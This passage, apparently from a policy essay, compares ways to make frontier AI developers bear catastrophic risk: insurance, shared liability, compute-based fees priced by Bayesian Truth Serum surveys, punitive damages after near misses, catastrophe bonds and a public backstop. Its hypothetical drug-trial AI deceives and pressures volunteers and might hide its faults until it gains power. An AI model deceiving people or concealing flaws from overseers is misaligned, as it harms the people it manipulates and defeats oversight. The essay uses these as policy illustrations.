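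Models change within months, but a policy need not stay in force after the information used to price it is out of date. Weil proposes annual policies that cover everything the developer does. Insurance for workplace injuries already works this way. The employer estimates its payroll at the start of the year and pays or gets back the difference in premium at the end. The existing policy would cover small updates to a model. The insurer would reassess the risk in response to a new frontier training run, the publication of a model that had been available only through the developer's own service, or the discovery of unexpected abilities.

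A new training run might go as follows:

1. The developer tells the insurer how much computing it plans to use, what it expects the model to be able to do, and how it will isolate the model.
2. The insurer sets a provisional premium and its conditions before training starts.
3. Evaluators test the model at agreed points during training. If it can do more than the developer expected, the developer keeps it isolated until the insurer has looked at the results.
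4. Before release, the insurer sets a new premium, demands further precautions or refuses to cover the release.

The law would have to make the developer wait at the last two steps. If the developer could go ahead while the insurer was still deciding, either the insurer would be covering a risk it hadn't agreed to or victims would have no cover. Waiting matters most before a developer publishes a model, because raising the premium afterwards wouldn't bring back the copies people had already made.

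Developers would complain that an insurer could delay a launch by weeks. Their competitors would face the same rule, but an insurer with too few experts could slow the whole industry without making it safer.

### How to tell whether insurers are supervising

An insurer that only collects premiums can look healthy for decades if disasters are rare. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of the insurer's work. American insurers already file their rates and policy wording with state officials, so a duty to file risk assessments would be an extension of existing practice. The following signs would suggest real supervision:

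- **Similar developers pay different premiums.** The insurer can name the precautions that explain the difference and the discount it gives for each.
- **Its own experts inspect.** They test models and isolation systems themselves, and some visits come without warning.
- **It sometimes refuses.** The file includes a delayed release, a rejected test plan or a customer turned away.
- **Prices change when the risk does.** A large training run or the publication of a model leads to a new assessment before the next annual renewal.
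- **Its ratings agree with independent evidence.** Developers that it rates as safer also do better in tests by outsiders and have fewer minor incidents.
- **It writes down what went wrong.** Investigators record which precautions failed and share the lessons with other developers, even when lawyers would prefer silence.
- **It keeps a large share of the risk.** An insurer that has passed almost all of a policy to reinsurers has little reason to inspect, unless the reinsurers make it.

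Some of these signs are easy to fake, since an insurer could give token discounts or send inspectors who find nothing. The comparison with independent evidence is therefore the most valuable, but it depends on somebody outside the insurer testing the models and collecting incident reports. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that officials spent about a decade hoping cyber insurers would gather such data, and Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring companies to report serious attacks.

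## Providing for losses larger than any policy

Even an insurer that inspects its customers well has no financial reason to worry about the part of a loss above its policy limit. Suppose the earlier developer, from which victims could collect $200 billion plus a $20 billion insurance policy, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the developer and its insurer together expect to pay only $22 million. A precaution that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $800 million a year, but the two companies would reject it because it would save them only $11 million.

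More money would not solve the whole problem. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil points out that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that a lesser disaster might leave no court able to hear a case. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that governments are judgment-proof against such risks too. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Nobody can check that estimate, but if it is right, ordinary liability and insurance deal with the smaller part of the expected harm.

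Legislators can look for more money to pay victims after a catastrophe, or they can charge developers for the risk before one happens.

### Making rivals share the bill

If a frontier developer is liable for more than it can pay, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the state associations that step in when an insurance company fails. The payments would be due only after an accident, like the retrospective premiums for nuclear reactors.

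Riskier developers would pay larger shares. Friedman suggests a formula based on each developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the federal deposit insurer sets what each bank pays. Suppose a small developer does $100 billion of harm and can pay only $10 billion. If the formula gives the three other developers risk scores of 5, 3 and 1, they split the remaining $90 billion by paying $50 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion.

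These inputs mostly measure size. A developer that spent a year improving its safeguards might use as much computing power as before, so its share would not fall. To lower the shares of more careful developers, a formula would need evidence about their safeguards, which is harder to collect and easier to dispute.

The simplest rule makes rivals pay only after the responsible developer has paid out everything it owns. That developer then loses as much as it would today, so sharing the cost does not make it more careless. But it has no new reason to be careful either, apart from the smaller chance of having to pay for others, so most of the improvement has to come from its rivals.

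Friedman expects developers to watch one another, agree on safety practices and audits, and share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in models. Developers now gain little by giving such tools away, but under his scheme they would save money if their rivals were safer.

The example gives a rough test of this. Suppose five developers could each pay $200 billion, and one of them could take the $100 million precaution. Halving the risk is worth $11 million a year to that developer and its insurer, and $10 million to each of the four rivals. The total is $51 million, so even acting together, the five would reject the $100 million precaution, although it is worth $800 million to society. Together they would gain from a precaution that cost $30 million, but no single company would pay for it. At least three would have to share the cost, and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

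Weil makes a similar point about joint liability in general. In the comments on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he estimates that it raises the largest harm victims could be compensated for by a factor of less than ten. A catastrophe might also cut the value of every AI company at once, so the rivals could be much poorer when they had to pay.

To monitor one another, AI developers would also have to show competitors their unreleased models and the methods behind them. Nuclear operators can inspect one another's reactors without learning much that would help them win customers. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would be legal under American antitrust law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Somebody would have to check that developers did not use the exemption to divide up markets or fix prices.

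Friedman would sometimes let rivals pay before the responsible developer had gone bankrupt, such as when it was close to a breakthrough in safety or when less scrupulous companies might buy its assets. This would bring back moral hazard, which he would limit by treating the rivals' money as a loan. He also argues that a developer that can't pay for its accidents already takes risks at the public's expense. Moving that cost to its rivals at least gives them a reason to object. Their objections would have little effect, though, unless they could penalize the developer, so shared liability would work better alongside a mutual insurer that could refuse cover. Friedman expects that developers might form one.

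### Charging a fee for each training run

Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers, or promise to pay what they owe, and charge them for it in advance. Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of "effective compute" would have to take part. Effective compute is the number of operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

The fee would work as follows:

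1. A government agency estimates the cost of various disasters.
2. Experts, including the developers, estimate how likely a training run of a given size is to cause each one.
3. Before training, the developer pays a fee based on these costs and probabilities.
4. If a disaster happens, the government pays the victims.

If the developer in the example does one training run a year, a full fee is $1.6 billion. If the fee reflects the developer's own precautions, the $100 million measure saves it $800 million in fees, so it takes the measure whether or not it could pay damages. The fee would also discourage the developer from risking human extinction, because it pays before any catastrophe happens. Trout accepts that the scheme resembles a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

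The proposal's weak point is that the fee might not reflect a developer's precautions. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity, which charged each plant according to its power output, because the only precaution it rewarded was building a smaller reactor. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question covers any model trained with a given amount. Two developers that use the same amount of compute could pay the same fee even if one was much more careful. He also mentions individual fees, which would solve this, but the experts would then need to know what each developer does.

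Trout would spend part of the money on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to a project when more developers support it. Under the standard formula, a project that got $1 million from each of four developers would receive $16 million in total, while one that got $4 million from a single developer would receive nothing from the government.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty

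Developers know a lot about their own risks but have a reason to understate them. Trout would survey them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each expert answers the question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the experts predicted and loses points if it is less common. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the average prediction. Experts also earn points for accurate predictions.

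The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will expect more of the other experts to be worried than an expert who hasn't. The average prediction combines predictions from both kinds of expert, so each expert should expect their own honest answer to be more common than the average prediction.

An example adapted from *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows the effect. A large group of experts must say whether a training run has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. They all start out believing that there is a 70 per cent chance the evidence is alarming, in which case 80 per cent of them will privately conclude "yes". Otherwise it is reassuring, and only 10 per cent will. An expert who concludes "yes" therefore predicts that 76 per cent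 of the others will say "yes", while one who concludes "no" predicts that 34 per cent will. The table gives the scores if everyone is honest.

| Evidence | Experts who answer "yes" | Average prediction for "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | 80% | 65% | 0.21 | −0.37 |
| Reassuring | 10% | 37% | −1.30 | 0.41 |

An expert who privately concludes "yes" thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the evidence is alarming. This expert can expect, on average, to gain 0.13 points by answering honestly and to lose 0.33 by answering "no". An expert who privately concludes "no" also does better by answering honestly.

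The method can fail in small groups. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that, under the same assumptions but with only three experts, an expert who concludes "yes" would lose 0.45 points by being honest and gain 0.30 by lying. The number of experts needed depends on what they believe beforehand, which the organizer doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes offer a version that works with as few as three people, but only for questions with two possible answers. Prelec's version allows more than two, though *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the answers have to be categories, so a survey about probabilities would need to offer ranges.

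Collusion is a larger danger. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, proves that a large group can't raise its score for answers by agreeing on how to reply. But when there are two possible answers, a group whose members all give the opposite of their true answer scores as well as an honest group, and colluding developers would also get lower fees. If everyone gives and predicts the same answer, they all score zero, so experts who agree completely earn nothing. Trout would fine colluders, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

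Paying developers enough to be honest could also be expensive. If a developer's false "no" lowered its $1.6 billion fee by 1 per cent, it would save $16 million. Since lying loses it 0.46 points on average, a point would have to be worth about $35 million to offset that saving. At that rate, an independent expert who honestly answered "yes" would lose $45 million if the evidence turned out to be reassuring. Trout's alternative of leaving a developer's own answer out of its fee calculation is better, because lying would then lower only its rivals' fees.

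Even a perfect survey would collect only experts' honest opinions, so the fee will be too low if they all underestimate a danger. Trout says that the method needs more testing, and no government appears to have based a charge of this size on it.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. When an AI system does moderate harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay these damages for the catastrophe it risked.

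His example is an AI system running a trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe to release. A system that hid its faults until it had more power might have done far more damage.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives a formula for each plaintiff's award, *S*:

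*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of the catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the harms for which victims could collect.

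Suppose the drug-trial system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $16 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is about $1.6 billion. It was also likely to do $400 million of ordinary harm, of which the plaintiffs suffered $10 million, or 2.5 per cent. If their injuries are as closely related to the catastrophe as the average harm, they receive 2.5 per cent of *N*, or $40 million, in punitive damages as well as their $10 million. If the relation is half as close, they receive $20 million in punitive damages.

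Across all the cases, the developer can expect to pay $1.6 billion in punitive damages, the same amount as the full fee under Trout's scheme. Preventing half of the ordinary injuries would not reduce that total, because the remaining victims would each get a larger share. The developer could reduce the total only by making the catastrophe less likely or by preventing every ordinary injury. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk of catastrophe would again be worth taking.

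Courts would have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe, estimate how likely it would be to do so if it could, and add up the results. They should judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. On AXRP, he responds to the worry that juries would get it wrong by saying that the awards need to be right only on average. Trout doubts that such erratic awards would lead developers to invest in safety, since hiring good lawyers might save them money more reliably.

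American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a merely careless developer would not have to pay them. No precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks courts could change these rules but could not easily do so for AI alone, so legislation is more likely to succeed.

The due process clause of the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In the example the ratio is 4 to 1. If the system had been likely to do only $40 million of ordinary harm, the plaintiffs' award would be $400 million, or 40 times their loss. The ratio is highest for systems that rarely do small harm but might cause a catastrophe, so the limit would weaken the rule for the systems to which it matters most.

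The proposal also depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most that a developer could insure. If that limit is $20 billion, they can deal with a catastrophe of $20 trillion, but with only ten near misses the figure falls to $200 billion. Even with many near misses, punitive damages could not deal with the most extreme risks. At about $10 million a life, the figure AXRP gives for American regulators, a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, four times that limit.

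A developer might also respond by preventing only the near misses. It could train the drug-trial system not to deceive volunteers, but never find out why the system was willing to. Weil acknowledges this danger and would have courts give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe. That helps only if experts can tell a real repair from a superficial one.

### Catastrophe bonds

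Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a disaster defined in the contract happened, the collateral would pay for losses. Otherwise, the investors would get it back at the end of the bond's term.

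The main advantage is that the money is there from the start, so victims do not have to rely on the developer or an insurer staying solvent. The money also comes from investors outside the insurance industry.

AI Frontiers estimates that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand another 8 to 12 per cent for taking an uncertain risk. The coupon would then be 10 to 14 per cent of the collateral, compared with the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers told Trout they might charge. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total, which is about what Trout thinks an insurer might cover for a single developer.

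AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a small fraction of a $16 trillion loss. The coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety. But a developer that paid $10 million a year could save at most that amount, a tenth of what the precaution in the example costs.

Defining the trigger is also difficult. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, but a verdict can take years, and investors would not want their money tied up for that long. It could instead pay when total losses from AI across the industry pass a certain level. That would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers.

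A parametric trigger, which pays when a measurable event happens, would be faster. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction. The attack on Hugging Face might have met that definition, although it was far from a catastrophe. A terrorist attack using a biological weapon made with a model's advice would not meet it, however many people died. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the collateral into escrow and a court later decides who gets it. This would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court's decision.

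Investors would also want extra compensation because a disaster serious enough to trigger the bond would probably lower technology share prices too. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean investors did not understand the contract.

### A public backstop

After the September 11 attacks, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from business policies. Construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the act, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, which businesses can decline, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack, according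 to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The program covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

Weil, like Allen, suggests a similar backstop for AI losses beyond what insurers can bear, and notes that Congress could choose a higher cap. The best argument for the backstop is that insurers might sell larger policies if they knew the most they could lose. Senator Crapo's office said in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* that terrorism cover became effectively unavailable when the terrorism program lapsed briefly in December 2014.

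But the program is an untested model for paying victims. Congressman Mike Flood's office, which supports it, says in *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026) that the program has never had to pay a claim. Congress also has to keep renewing it. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate.

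The main objection to a backstop is that it can make insurers less demanding about safety. Suppose an insurer has sold a $20 billion policy to a firm whose accident would use up the whole limit. The $50 million safety measure from the earlier example, which cuts the yearly risk by 0.6 percentage points, saves the insurer $120 million a year. Now suppose the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above $5 billion. The insurer's largest loss falls to $8 billion, and the measure saves it only $48 million, which is less than the measure costs, so the insurer no longer has a financial reason to insist on it.

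The loss of caution matters more for AI than for terrorism. The owner of an office building can do little to stop terrorists from attacking it, so the loss is small, but an AI developer decides how to train, test and release its models.

Trout answers this kind of objection by arguing that governments can't credibly promise to leave victims of a great disaster without help. Developers and insurers may already be counting on public money, and charging for it in advance would make them more careful than giving it away afterward. The program's design can also limit any loss of caution. A backstop that starts above both the private policy and everything the developer could pay leaves the insurer and the developer with as much to lose as before. If it starts lower, the government should be able to recover its money from the developer. Neither version gives anyone a new reason to take care unless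 the developer pays a fee that reflects its risk.

### Acting before the harm or paying after it

The next table compares the arrangements for the developer with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe. The second column shows how much those who pay under each arrangement would gain per year if that risk were halved. Society would gain $800 million a year.

| Arrangement | Value of halving the risk | When money changes hands | Could it discourage a risk of extinction? |
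| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's assets and a $20 billion policy | $11 million | Premiums before, damages after | Hardly |
| Shared residual liability among five developers | $51 million | After | Hardly |
| Government indemnity with a fee | Up to $800 million | Fee before, compensation after | Yes, if experts can estimate the risk |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $800 million | After a near miss, before a catastrophe | Yes, if near misses are common enough |
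| Catastrophe bond | Less than $10 million | Coupon before, collateral after | Hardly |
| Public backstop without a fee | Nothing extra | After | No |

Only the fee and the near-miss damages could make a developer treat most of the catastrophic risk as its own cost. The other measures mainly raise more money for survivors, which may still be worth doing. A government could combine both kinds, for example with a backstop to compensate victims and a fee to discourage the risk.

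Fees and damages also fail in some circumstances. A dangerous model might cause a catastrophe without warning, or before courts had decided their first cases. Experts might disagree so widely about a new kind of model that any fee would be arbitrary. A government that ran its own models could refuse to let victims sue, and its officials would care less about money than company managers do. A foreign developer might ignore both the fee and the court.

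Direct safety regulation is then the only tool left, and it too can reach a foreign developer only with the help of that developer's government. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they approve drugs. He generally prefers liability because nobody yet knows which rules would make an advanced model safe, and he blames nuclear regulation for almost stopping the development of nuclear power. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. But Weil's concession that governments may need to approve models supports their view for catastrophes that give no warning.

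Under an approval rule, officials can refuse permission until the developer has shown that the risk is acceptably low, so they don't need to know how to make a model safe. They will sometimes refuse a useful model or approve a dangerous one. But setting a fee requires a numerical estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 100 times too low, a developer can pay the fee and go ahead, and no one could correct the fee afterwards if the model caused extinction.
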